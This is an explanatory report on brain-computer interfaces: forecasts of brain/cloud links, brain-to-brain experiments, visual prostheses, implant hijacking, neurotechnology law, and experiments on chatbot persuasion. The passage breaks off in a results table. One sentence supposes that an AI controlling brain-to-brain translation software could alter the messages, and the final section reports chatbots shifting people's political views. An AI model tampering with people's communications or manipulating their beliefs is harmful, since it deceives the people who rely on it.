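Martins and colleagues find it conceivable that all this will exist within 20 to 30 years of their paper, or between 2039 and 2049. They open with a line from a 2014 TED talk in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would connect the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud, making human thinking a hybrid of the two. The line gives no date. The two forecasts are not independent, since the paper lists Kurzweil Technologies among its authors' affiliations.

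Going from 1,024 contacts to one per neuron takes about 26 doublings, so the forecast of 20 to 30 years would require the number to double every 9 to 14 months. In 2013 Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University could record almost 2,000 brain cells at once. Its researchers hoped to reach between 10,000 and 30,000 within five years, according to Duke Health's *Brain-to-brain interface allows transmission of tactile and motor information between rats*. Even that goal required a doubling only every 15 to 26 months, a slower pace than the forecast requires.

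Martins and colleagues would probably object to judging their forecast by electrodes, since they also think that current methods cannot scale to a whole brain. But then the forecast depends on a new technology that has no record of progress to extrapolate. They mention the exponential improvement of computing, but computers and networks are the parts of the system that already exist. For the part inside the head, experimenters have made some components, such as a transistor on a bent silicon nanowire that records from within a single cell. The robots themselves, which the paper shows in artists' impressions, need diamond-like materials from a "nanofactory", and in 2019 a collaboration led by Freitas and Ralph Merkle was still trying to build the first one.

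The brain/cloud proposal appeared in a neuroscience journal, but this is better evidence that the idea has become respectable than that it would work. According to Schmitz (2021), in *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures*, established neuroscientists had for decades mostly regarded transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, as crackpots. She says the two groups have more recently begun to cite each other approvingly, and gives the brain/cloud paper as an example.

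### Devices small enough to inject

The nearest thing to these robots so far is part chip and part living cell. Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, attached tiny electronic devices to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected the hybrids into the blood of mice. Monocytes naturally gather at inflammation, and these ones carried the devices to an inflamed region of the brain and lodged there. The devices convert light into electricity, and they stimulated neurons around the region with a precision of 30 µm. The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants* gives the hybrids' diameter as 10 µm. (MIT News describes the electronics as a billionth the length of a grain of rice, which would make them smaller than an atom.)

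This is progress on delivery and immune response. Deblina Sarkar, who led the work, told HealthDay that the living cells hide the electronics from the immune system and pass through the intact blood–brain barrier. Martins and colleagues had suggested copying white blood cells, and her team used the cells themselves. Ordinary nanoparticles do much worse, with at least 90% of those injected into a vein ending up in other organs instead of reaching the brain.

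The precision is also impressive. By the brain/cloud paper's figures for human cortex, a cube 30 µm on each side contains about one neuron, but it also contains roughly 7,500 synapses, and the proposal requires access to each one. The hybrids also travel to inflamed tissue, so to make Anna see a glow over the rooftops this way, someone would first have to inflame the right part of her visual cortex. On a page it reviewed in July 2026, the NIH Common Fund still treats safety and effectiveness in humans as an open question and lists recording from the brain as a possible future use.

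Other injectable devices work without cells. *Ultrasound-Assisted multimodal neuromodulation via nanosystems* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues injected carbon-coated piezoelectric particles, which produce a voltage under pressure, into a rodent's brain. When the researchers applied ultrasound, nearby neurons became active. Ultrasound presumably affects all the particles in its path, so this method can excite a patch of tissue but could not easily create a detailed pattern of activity within it.

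Martins and colleagues describe a flexible electronic mesh for recording neurons that unfolds after passing through a needle as narrow as 100 µm. Researchers have used such meshes to follow individual neurons for eight months or more, and found no evidence of a chronic immune response after a year. Supplying power gets harder as devices shrink. For "neural dust", a design for free-floating sensors 10 to 100 µm across, ultrasound could deliver about 500 microwatts, but electromagnetic waves only 40 picowatts at a similar size, less than a ten-millionth as much. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* still listed bandwidth, delay, power, heat and biocompatibility as unsolved problems in January 2026.

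### What has passed between brains

Linking two brains is much easier if the message is very short. Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues (2013) linked pairs of rats in *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*. A light showed an "encoder" rat which of two levers to press for water. As it pressed, electrodes recorded spikes in its motor cortex, which controls movement. A computer compared the spike count with an average from earlier trials and converted the difference into electrical pulses, which it delivered to the motor cortex of a "decoder" rat in another box. The decoder had the same levers but no light to guide it.

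The decoders chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 78% when the experimenters sent the pulses directly to the same rats. If the errors fell evenly on both levers, 64% amounts to 0.06 bits per trial, or about three bits in a session of 48 trials. In a second task, the encoder used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was narrow or wide, and the decoders scored 62%. They did equally well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

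Nicolelis, the senior researcher, told Duke Health that his team was creating "a single central nervous system made up of two rat brains". The training makes that hard to accept. Before the experimenters linked the rats, they taught the decoders that many pulses meant one lever and a single pulse meant the other. A rat could presumably learn the same rule with beeps. The encoder got extra water when the decoder chose correctly, but no signal travelled back from the decoder's brain. Nicolelis also noted that cells in the decoder's touch cortex came to respond both to its own whiskers and to the encoder's. But the electrodes stimulated that same area, so its cells' response is unsurprising.

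Experiments on people have avoided surgery by recording the sender's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and stimulating the receiver's brain with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head (transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS). *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes three pairs of people defending a city in a video game. The sender could see incoming rockets but had no controls, and imagined moving the right hand to fire. In a building about a mile away, a TMS pulse made the receiver's right hand jerk upwards and drop onto a touchpad. The pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets, and none when the experimenters turned the coil over so that it could not move the hand. Between 4 and 13 bits of information were transmitted in each block of 10 to 16 trials.

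The receivers were listening to music or an audiobook and could not see the game. They received a twitch but no information about the rocket. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the stories in which a machine moves someone's body, and as in those stories, it did not change the person's beliefs.

*Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014), published the same year, describes sending the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving the hands to send a 1 and the feet to send a 0. In France, a robot turned a TMS coil so that its pulse either did or did not produce a phosphene, a spot of light seen without any light entering the eye. The receivers wore eye masks and earplugs and said aloud whether they saw one.

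Each word took 20 bits, which the experimenters sent seven times, for a total of 140. At two bits per minute, a four-letter word took 70 minutes. The repetition was necessary because 11% of the bits in the first transmission arrived wrong. At that rate, a single copy would have had about a 10% chance of arriving intact, while a majority vote among seven copies raises the chance to over 90%. The experimenters also scrambled the order of the bits, so the receivers could not have recognised a word as it arrived. They saw flashes, and someone had to decode their answers to get "hola".

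*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), the experiment with the Tetris-like game, added a third person. Five groups each played 16 rounds. The two senders could see the gap at the bottom of the screen and looked at one of two flickering lights to indicate whether the block should turn. The receiver, who could not see the gap, saw a phosphene for yes and nothing for no, and an on-screen prompt identified the sender of each pulse. The senders then saw the receiver's choice and could send a correction. On average the groups got 13 of 16 rounds right, compared with 8 expected by chance. Each message was a single bit, but because of errors and disagreements the receiver's decisions shared only 0.336 bits of information with those of the more reliable sender.

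*Direct Communication Between Brains* (2021), a systematic review, found that even the more complex applications sent only binary information. The brain/cloud proposal would need a data rate more than a billion billion times that of the link between India and France.

Joint action may need less than this, because the participants do not have to share any experience. In one study that Martins and colleagues describe, three monkeys with implants moved a virtual arm together. Each saw only a two-dimensional display, and none knew that the arm was moving in three dimensions. Jiang and colleagues describe linked rats that solved a weather-forecasting problem while unaware of the task or of each other. These animals acted together as a hive mind might, but only because a computer combined their signals, and the experimenters decided what the combination meant.

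### Why one brain's signals mean little in another

Neurons in one person's brain don't match those in another's one for one, because each brain develops its own wiring through growth and learning. Even if a perfect device recorded Anna's neurons as she watched a fire, it couldn't simply make the same neurons fire in her brother's brain. The brain/cloud proposal includes a detailed map of each user's brain, but having both maps is not enough to translate one person's signals into the other's. Without that translation, transparent shadowing would send the attendee signals for synapses that only the host has.

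People's brains share a rough layout, which is why the experiments worked. A pulse at the back of the head can make someone see a flash, and one over the motor cortex can lift a hand. But the experimenters still had to calibrate every receiver separately. Rao and colleagues marked a grid of 16 points a centimetre apart on each receiver's cap and stimulated them one by one until the hand moved. Grau and colleagues needed between 57 and 90% of their machine's maximum power, depending on the person. Even the rough layout is uncertain for abstract thoughts. Rao and colleagues expected brain-to-brain links in the near future to carry only sights, sounds and movements, because scientists understand much less about how the brain encodes concepts.

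In the human experiments, researchers avoided the problem by agreeing on a code in advance. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) notes that earlier links joined brain areas or senses that do not correspond. For example, an imagined hand movement became a flash of light, which meant 1 only because the researchers had decided it would.

*Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019) describes an experiment that complicates this view. Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while trained rats did a short-term memory task. When they delivered those patterns to the brains of untrained rats, the untrained rats did better at the task. Some patterns may therefore carry over between similar animals doing the same thing. But the improvement does not show that the untrained rats remembered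 anything from the trained rats' lives.

Recent decoders can also transfer between people, to a degree. In a typical approach, researchers show two people the same film and record both brains. They then look for a table of weights W that best predicts one person's responses from the other's:

response of person B ≈ W × response of person A

With such a table, a decoder trained on one person can read the other after much less training. This works best with coarse measurements. A cube of cortex 3 millimetres across, about the size of the units in many brain scans, contains over a million neurons, and averages over that many cells can be similar in two people even when the individual cells differ. A table linking every synapse in one brain to every synapse in another would need about 6 × 10²⁸ entries.

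These decoders make it faster to learn to read a new person's brain activity, though that person still has to lie in a scanner and watch the film. They help much less with writing to the brain. Someone who knows only that a region of Anna's brain becomes more active when she sees flames still doesn't know which of its million neurons to stimulate, or in what order, to make her see them.

If engineers ever solve the translation problem, every message between brains will pass through translation software, and an AI that controlled the software could change the messages. BrainNet included a small version of this. In 10 of the 16 rounds, the program reversed everything one of the two senders sent. False flashes looked exactly like true ones, but the receivers still learned to rely on the other sender because the screen showed them at the end of each round whether the block had fitted.

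## Writing sensations into the brain with implants

The flashes of light, or phosphenes, in the brain-to-brain experiments came from a magnetic coil held against the head. Electrodes inside the brain can produce much smaller phosphenes, and a few blind volunteers have tested whether patterns of them could replace some of their lost sight. These visual prostheses are among the most developed ways to write sensations into the brain, so they are a good guide to how close anyone is to making a person see something an operator has chosen.

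### From a camera to a flash

CORTIVIS, a Spanish project, has tested one such device. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, describe a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Surgeons put a grid of 96 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, into her visual cortex and took it out six months later.

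Towards the end of the study she used the implant with a camera mounted on her spectacles. If a white square appears on a monitor in front of her, the camera films it. A processor filters the image to bring out its main features and converts the result into a stream of electrode addresses, and a stimulator sends bursts of current to those electrodes. When neurons around an electrode respond, she may see a phosphene, usually a colourless pinpoint of light. In most of the experiments, each burst had 50 pulses and lasted a sixth of a second. In each pulse the current flowed one way for 170 millionths of a second and then back, so that no charge built up in the tissue.

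The light's position depends on the electrode. The visual cortex contains a distorted map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of tissue handle neighbouring parts of the view. Her grid was in the right hemisphere, so all her phosphenes appeared slightly to the left of centre. She had to move her head to scan the monitor for the square. She pointed to the correct one of four positions in all 150 trials, and two days of training cut her time from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds.

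Of the 96 electrodes, 88 produced phosphenes. The mean threshold, the current at which she saw a phosphene half the time, was 66.8 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), with individual electrodes ranging from 7 to 128. Earlier devices that rested on the surface of the brain needed several thousand microamperes. But the same pulse did not always produce a phosphene. In one test, the experimenters sent current through one electrode ten times with identical settings. The neurons around it fired more each time, but she saw a phosphene only on the last four.

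When the experimenters stimulated up to 16 electrodes together, the most their equipment could handle, she recognised the letters i, L, C, V and O. She named some of them without prompting, but the formal test gave her only two letters to choose from. She was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters could not produce the whole alphabet, and their patterns sometimes produced unexpected results. For example, she saw an L when they stimulated two separate groups of electrodes that they had not expected to look like one.

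Like many blind people, she already saw occasional spontaneous phosphenes, and just after the operation they came every five to ten seconds. At first she could not tell these from the ones the implant produced. She needed two months of almost daily sessions, in which a tone marked each stimulation, to learn the difference. She then detected 947 of 1,000 real stimulations and reported a phosphene in only 23 of 500 trials in which the tone sounded but no current flowed. An artificial flash can therefore pass for a spontaneous one, at least for a while, though a complex scene such as a burning street would be much harder to fake.

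### Why more electrodes do not simply add pixels

Phosphenes do not combine like pixels, so a million electrodes would not necessarily produce a good picture. When Fernández's team stimulated two electrodes at once, the woman saw a single, larger phosphene 76.4% of the time. When they stimulated the second more than a quarter of a second after the first, she usually saw two separate phosphenes, even if the electrodes were only 0.4 millimetres apart.

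Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues (2022), in *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex*, found similar merging with electrodes on the brain's surface. They tested 313 groups of electrodes in 11 sighted people with epilepsy, who had the electrodes for medical monitoring. Paired electrodes less than 4 millimetres apart tended to produce one phosphene, and those further apart tended to produce two. Three electrodes gave a consistent pattern, but the whole pattern could shift, rotate or change size from one trial to the next. None of the groups produced a recognisable form. The patients could still tell some patterns apart, so an experimenter could use those patterns as a code, much as the brain-to-brain experiments used single flashes.

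Finer electrodes would limit how far the current spreads. However, Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, argue that the brain itself sets a limit. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to light in one patch of the view, called its receptive field. In their computer model, a phosphene is the sum of the receptive fields of all the neurons that the current activates, so shrinking the electrode cannot shrink the phosphene below the size of those fields. They describe the spread of a field along its longer axis, in degrees of the view, as:

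spread = 0.16 + 0.08 × distance from the centre of gaze

This gives 0.16 degrees at the centre and 0.96 degrees at a point 10 degrees to the side. For comparison, the full moon is about half a degree wide. The model predicts little gain in sharpness from stimulating a patch of tissue less than half a millimetre in radius. The phosphenes may even become harder to interpret, because neurons in a small patch tend to respond most to lines of similar orientation, which gives the phosphene a stretched or complicated shape. Volunteers with very small electrodes have informally described phosphenes about half a degree across as "amoeba" and "crosses".

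Natural vision is much sharper than a single receptive field would allow because the brain interprets the pattern of activity across many neurons with overlapping fields. An electrode makes neighbouring neurons fire together, which loses most of that pattern. Adding electrodes in the area that serves the centre of gaze, where people see best, therefore mostly produces overlapping phosphenes. Fine and Boynton simulated three layouts and judged that the one with the fewest electrodes, spaced according to phosphene size, gave the clearest picture. Their model covers only one visual area and ignores interactions between neurons, but its predictions of how phosphenes grow with distance from the centre of gaze had a correlation of 0.88 with patients' drawings.

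One way to avoid merging is to draw the shape point by point. Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, traced letters across the cortex with a moving current. Blind and sighted participants recognised the traced letters, but not letters made by stimulating all the electrodes at once. Tracing is slow, however. Each electrode was on for 50 milliseconds, with a gap of 50 milliseconds before the next, so a letter with six points would take more than half a second, during which a car crossing the user's path would move several metres.

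### Letting a neural network choose the pulses

Because phosphenes combine so awkwardly, an engineer cannot simply look up the currents that would produce a given picture. Researchers increasingly use machine learning to find them. The usual method starts with a program that predicts what a user would see. van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024), in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, built one that takes the settings for every electrode and draws the expected phosphenes. It calculates their size as follows:

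width of phosphene = width of activated cortex ÷ cortical magnification

Cortical magnification is the number of millimetres of cortex that process each degree of the visual field. As a hypothetical example, if the current activates a patch of cortex 0.6 millimetres wide, the phosphene is 0.2 degrees wide where magnification is 3 millimetres per degree, and 2 degrees wide where it is 0.3.

Engineers then train a second program, the encoder, to choose the pulses. The encoder takes a camera image and outputs settings for each electrode, and the simulator draws the resulting phosphenes. A third program, the decoder, estimates the useful information in the image from the phosphenes alone. The engineers measure the error and calculate how a small change in each part of the encoder would affect it, which they can do because every step in the simulator is differentiable. They adjust the encoder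 to reduce the error and repeat the process with many images. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes methods that also use a person's responses to adapt the encoder to them. It reports that, for retinal implants, a trained encoder did much better than converting each pixel's brightness directly into current.

An encoder trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. By default, van der Grinten and colleagues' program draws round phosphenes that do not affect one another, but some pairs merged in the CORTIVIS volunteer. Researchers can change this setting. Their formula also lets a phosphene shrink indefinitely as the activated patch shrinks, whereas Fine and Boynton's model has a minimum phosphene size. An encoder trained on the wrong assumption could produce a picture that is clear in the simulator but blurred for the patient.

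It could also specify unsafe currents. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) automatically varied the images they fed to encoders for the retina and the cortex, and checked the output against limits such as the charge at each electrode and the total current. The encoders, trained for image clarity but not for safety, exceeded the limits in many different ways. In a real device, hardware or built-in software would normally trim or drop such pulses.

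Researchers have begun early clinical evaluations of trained encoders, so AI is starting to determine what enters some people's visual systems. For now, the encoders are meant to reproduce the camera's image. An operator who gave them a different image to reproduce could make the user see something else, but only something the implant can show with a few dozen blurred dots.

### The implants of late 2026

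No visual prosthesis implanted in the cortex was available for ordinary clinical use in February 2026, according to *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026). The trials are small, as the table shows. Most of the table's figures come from *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Device | Position | Electrodes or pixels | People | What users can do |
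|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 | 38 | Read, in some cases, with zoom |
| Orion | On the visual cortex | 60 | 6 | Locate fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar |
| CORTIVIS | In the visual cortex | 96 or 100 | 4 | Recognise a few letters and locate a square |
| Illinois Tech | In the visual cortex | 400 to 544 | 3 | See very crudely; the trial is testing practical benefits |
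| Blindsight | Visual cortex | – | None disclosed | – |

The third Illinois Tech implant, which Rush University Medical Center announced on 29 October, has 34 wireless stimulators with 16 electrodes each, compared with 25 and 32 stimulators in the first two volunteers. Philip Troyk, whose team developed the device, told Laws that the surgeons targeted exact locations this time, whereas before they had used their own discretion. If Fine and Boynton are right about spacing, this careful placement could help more than the extra electrodes. Troyk reported no lasting side effects in any of the three volunteers, and he wants to move the tests from the laboratory into their daily lives.

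Neuralink's Blindsight would also send camera images to the visual cortex. In June 2025 the company's co-founder Elon Musk said that the first implants would come in six to 12 months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* points out that this period passed without a published human implant. On 1 November 2026 Loupia (2026), in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, reported Musk's claim that the device was ready and needed only regulators' approval. On 3 December Musk called the first human implant imminent. zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, expects it before the end of the year, but notes that Neuralink had disclosed no human data and had no vision trial on the US clinical trials register. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up its review but is not evidence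 that it works.

The device with the best results, Science Corporation's PRIMA, is implanted in the eye rather than the brain. It is a chip for people who have lost their central vision to advanced macular degeneration. Special glasses film the scene and project it onto the chip as near-infrared light, which the chip converts into electrical signals. In July 2026 the company announced approval to treat patients in the European Union (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). One French patient has finished a 300-page novel. With zoom, some users reached an acuity of 20/42, which means they could read at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can read at 42 (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in neuroprostheses*). But the company's chief executive, Max Hodak, still compares the view to looking through a straw.

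PRIMA has fewer pixels than the latest Illinois Tech device has electrodes, so its advantage probably comes from its position. The retina's surviving layers, the optic nerve and the visual cortex can all process its signal in roughly the usual way. This route would be more useful to a deceiver than the cortex, because PRIMA users can read. But controlling what the glasses project is much like controlling a screen, and users can take the glasses off.

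One participant in the CORTIVIS trial, a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years, unexpectedly regained some natural sight. Two days after surgery, while researchers were testing the electrodes, he said he could see lights and movement in the room. They suspected spontaneous phosphenes, but when one of them moved their arms, he described the arms' position correctly every time. Alfaro and colleagues found that his natural acuity rose to 23 times its starting level within six months and was still 11 times the starting level 18 months after the implant was removed, though he remained within the range classed as blindness. This is a single case without a control, so the stimulation may not have caused the improvement.

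### Touch, faces and objects

Electrodes can produce sensations of touch as well as vision. Implants in the part of the cortex that handles touch, described by He and colleagues, have let people feel edges, movement and simple shapes such as T and O that seemed to be on the hand. Copying the natural rhythm of neurons, with a strong burst at the start and end of each contact, raised the number of pressure levels participants could tell apart from 8 to 11. Stimulating through several electrodes raised it to 19.5. In another study, participants adjusted the signal themselves until it felt warm, cool or smooth.

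To make someone see an object instead of a dot, an operator would probably have to stimulate higher visual areas, where neurons respond to things like faces. These areas don't contain a simple map of the visual field. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used an artificial neural network in place of such a map. They matched points in the network to electrodes in two macaques by comparing the responses of both to thousands of images. They then used the network to predict which electrode would most strongly bias a monkey's choice between two pictures. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual ones (r = 0.53) but were too large. A second experiment, with one monkey, found a significant shift in the intended direction. The monkeys were already looking at an image and choosing between two answers, so the stimulation could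 have shifted their choices without making them see a new image.

A few patients have reported more vivid effects. *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues, 2012) describes a man who was looking at one of the doctors while an area of his brain that responds to faces was stimulated. The doctor's features seemed to warp into someone else's. *Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who briefly saw parts of a face on ordinary objects, such as a ball. These are the closest that stimulation has come to the hallucinations in fiction. But both men were in hospital with electrodes implanted to study their epilepsy, and the doctors discovered the effects by trying each site. They could turn a distortion on and off, but could not choose whose face appeared.

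### Perception and memory in mice

Experimenters have much finer control in mice because they can use optogenetics, which genetically alters particular neurons so that light makes them fire. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick a spout when they saw stripes at one angle but not at another. The researchers recorded which neurons responded to the first pattern. When they later activated a few of those neurons with a laser, in some cases only two, the mice licked even though there were no stripes on the screen.

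The experimenters could measure only licking, so the mice may have seen stripes or may have had only a vague sense that it was time to lick. Either way, the mice had learned from real stripes what those neurons' activity meant.

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) went further in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, making mice fear a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They let the mice explore a harmless chamber, A, and made the hippocampal neurons active there sensitive to light. The next day they put the mice in a different chamber, B, and shocked their feet while shining light on those neurons. When the mice returned to A, they froze in fear. They did not freeze in a third chamber, so they had not simply become more fearful everywhere.

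This is the best evidence that someone can write a false memory directly into a brain. But the experimenters added only the connection between the mouse's memory of A, which came from its own visit, and its fear, which came from real shocks. To do the same to Anna, someone would need to alter neurons deep in her brain, record the right ones while she walked down the next street, and reactivate them later while something else hurt or frightened her. She might then feel afraid in that street, but she would not remember a fire.

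### Moods and convictions

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes well below the cortex, treats Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. It can also change mood abruptly. Bejjani, Damier and colleagues (1999) report an extreme case in *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation*. A 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression began to cry during a test of one electrode contact and said she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds after doctors switched off the current.

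Brain stimulation can also change a person's tastes. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man who received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never meant much to him. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The change was unintended, and nobody would know how to repeat it with another singer.

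An experiment during brain surgery went further and used electricity to produce false beliefs directly. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues stimulated part of the parietal lobe in awake patients. At low currents the patients felt an urge to move a hand, a foot or their lips. At higher currents some were convinced that they had moved, although sensors on their muscles recorded nothing. But the position of the electrode determined what the beliefs were about, and they were limited to movements of the patient's own body.

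None of these experiments shows how to write a chosen belief into the brain. Engineers can aim a phosphene because the visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and they can bias a choice between two pictures because they have recorded how neurons respond to pictures. They have no comparable map for "the next street is on fire". That belief draws on Anna's knowledge of the street, of fire and of who told her, and her brain may not necessarily store it in any one place. Her other beliefs could also undermine it. If she suddenly felt certain of a fire but could see no smoke and had heard no alarm, she might well suspect that something was wrong with her.

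Stimulation could still make other kinds of manipulation easier. The Parkinson's patient's mood came with bleak thoughts, and someone feeling artificially induced dread might be quicker to believe a message about a fire. This is speculative, but inducing dread would require less of the implant than writing the belief itself, because the message would supply the content.

### Could someone hijack an implant?

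Many implants have wireless links so that doctors can adjust them without surgery, and these links need protection. In 2008 Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that an outsider could change the settings of a commercial heart defibrillator. *Brainjacking*, a 2016 paper by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, describes what similar access to a brain implant might allow. No malicious attack on a patient through a brain implant is publicly documented.

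The most plausible harms are crude. An intruder might stop a treatment, so that a patient's tremor returns, or might cause pain, unwanted movements or a change of mood. With a visual prosthesis, he might blind the user at a dangerous moment or fill her view with meaningless flashes. He might also steal recordings of her brain activity. Deep brain stimulators seem a more serious target than visual prostheses, because far more people have them and they run all day, often from an implanted battery. But their effects on mood vary between patients, and a sudden change would probably send the patient to her doctor.

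Several things limit what an intruder could do. Many implants communicate only over short distances. The Illinois Tech stimulators receive power and instructions from outside the head, so they cannot work without external equipment. Built-in caps on current protect the tissue but would not stop a false pattern made of safe pulses. To create a meaningful pattern, an intruder would also need a map of that user's phosphenes.

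A less dramatic risk, that a manufacturer withdraws its support, has already affected patients. About 400 people received the Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes. Zhou and colleagues report that its maker discontinued it in 2019 for financial reasons, which raised concerns about who would maintain the devices and treat late complications. A user's perception may therefore depend on a company's finances long before anyone tries to hack the implant.

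### Rules for reading and rules for writing

Most new laws on neurotechnology protect information taken from the brain. Fewer deal with what a device puts in.

The broadest international text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It applies to writing sensations into the brain because it covers technology that modulates the nervous system as well as technology that measures it. It also addresses mental privacy, freedom of thought and manipulation. The recommendation does not bind governments, which must pass their own laws to give it legal force.

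Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Because the amendment protects brain activity as well as information, it gives people a basis for complaint if a device alters their brains. The best-known case so far, however, was about reading brain data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a headset.

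US law focuses more clearly on data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and both define it as information obtained by measuring the nervous system. The MIND Act, a bill three senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle such data and what protections are missing. Its sponsors mentioned manipulation of behaviour among their concerns, but the bill deals mainly with data. An implant that stimulated the brain and recorded nothing would produce no neural data under the two state laws, so they would barely affect it.

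Older rules cover more of the gap. A company needs FDA permission to sell a visual implant in the United States, and since 2023 makers of connected medical devices have also had to submit plans for finding and fixing security flaws. In Europe, the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques could apply to an AI system that worked through an implant, if the system met the Act's conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm. Medical regulators mainly assess whether a device is safe and does what its maker promises. They would have good reason to reject an implant that caused seizures, but prosecuting someone who used an approved implant to show its owner a false picture would be more a job for the criminal courts.

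## Changing beliefs through conversation

A chatbot can tell Anna that the next street is on fire without stimulating her visual cortex. It is easier to study whether she believes this than to study what an electrode makes her see, because an experimenter only has to ask her. Most experiments so far have studied beliefs about policies, election candidates and conspiracy theories.

### How a persuasion experiment works

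Suppose Anna joins such an experiment. She rates her agreement with the statement that her town needs another fire station at 40 out of 100. She then discusses the statement for 15 minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade her, and afterwards her rating is 55.

The chatbot may not deserve credit for all 15 points. People often answer a little differently the second time, and she might have changed her mind just by thinking about fire stations. Experimenters therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which chats about something unrelated, and subtract:

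effect = change in the persuaded group − change in the control group

If the persuaded group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 42, the effect is 10 percentage points (pp), the unit for a shift on a 0-to-100 scale. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but both may still differ from the public because everyone in them agreed to take part in a paid conversation.

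The experiment with more than 42,000 people that Simon describes worked this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the researchers also compared conversations with fixed messages from the same models. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 3 percentage points further than its fixed message did, which made them 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 percentage points, or 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

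Americans seem more attached to their candidates than to their views on policy. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020, partly because advertisements have so little effect. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, and 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers seven models and more than 19,000 people,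 also found chatbots more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who are unusually good at changing minds, a harder test than beating an advertisement. They ran four experiments with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, between October 2025 and May 2026, including 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on attitudes, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether the other party was a human or an AI. The AI was one of several models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

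The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance to do well. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

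| Human persuaders | People | Conversations | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
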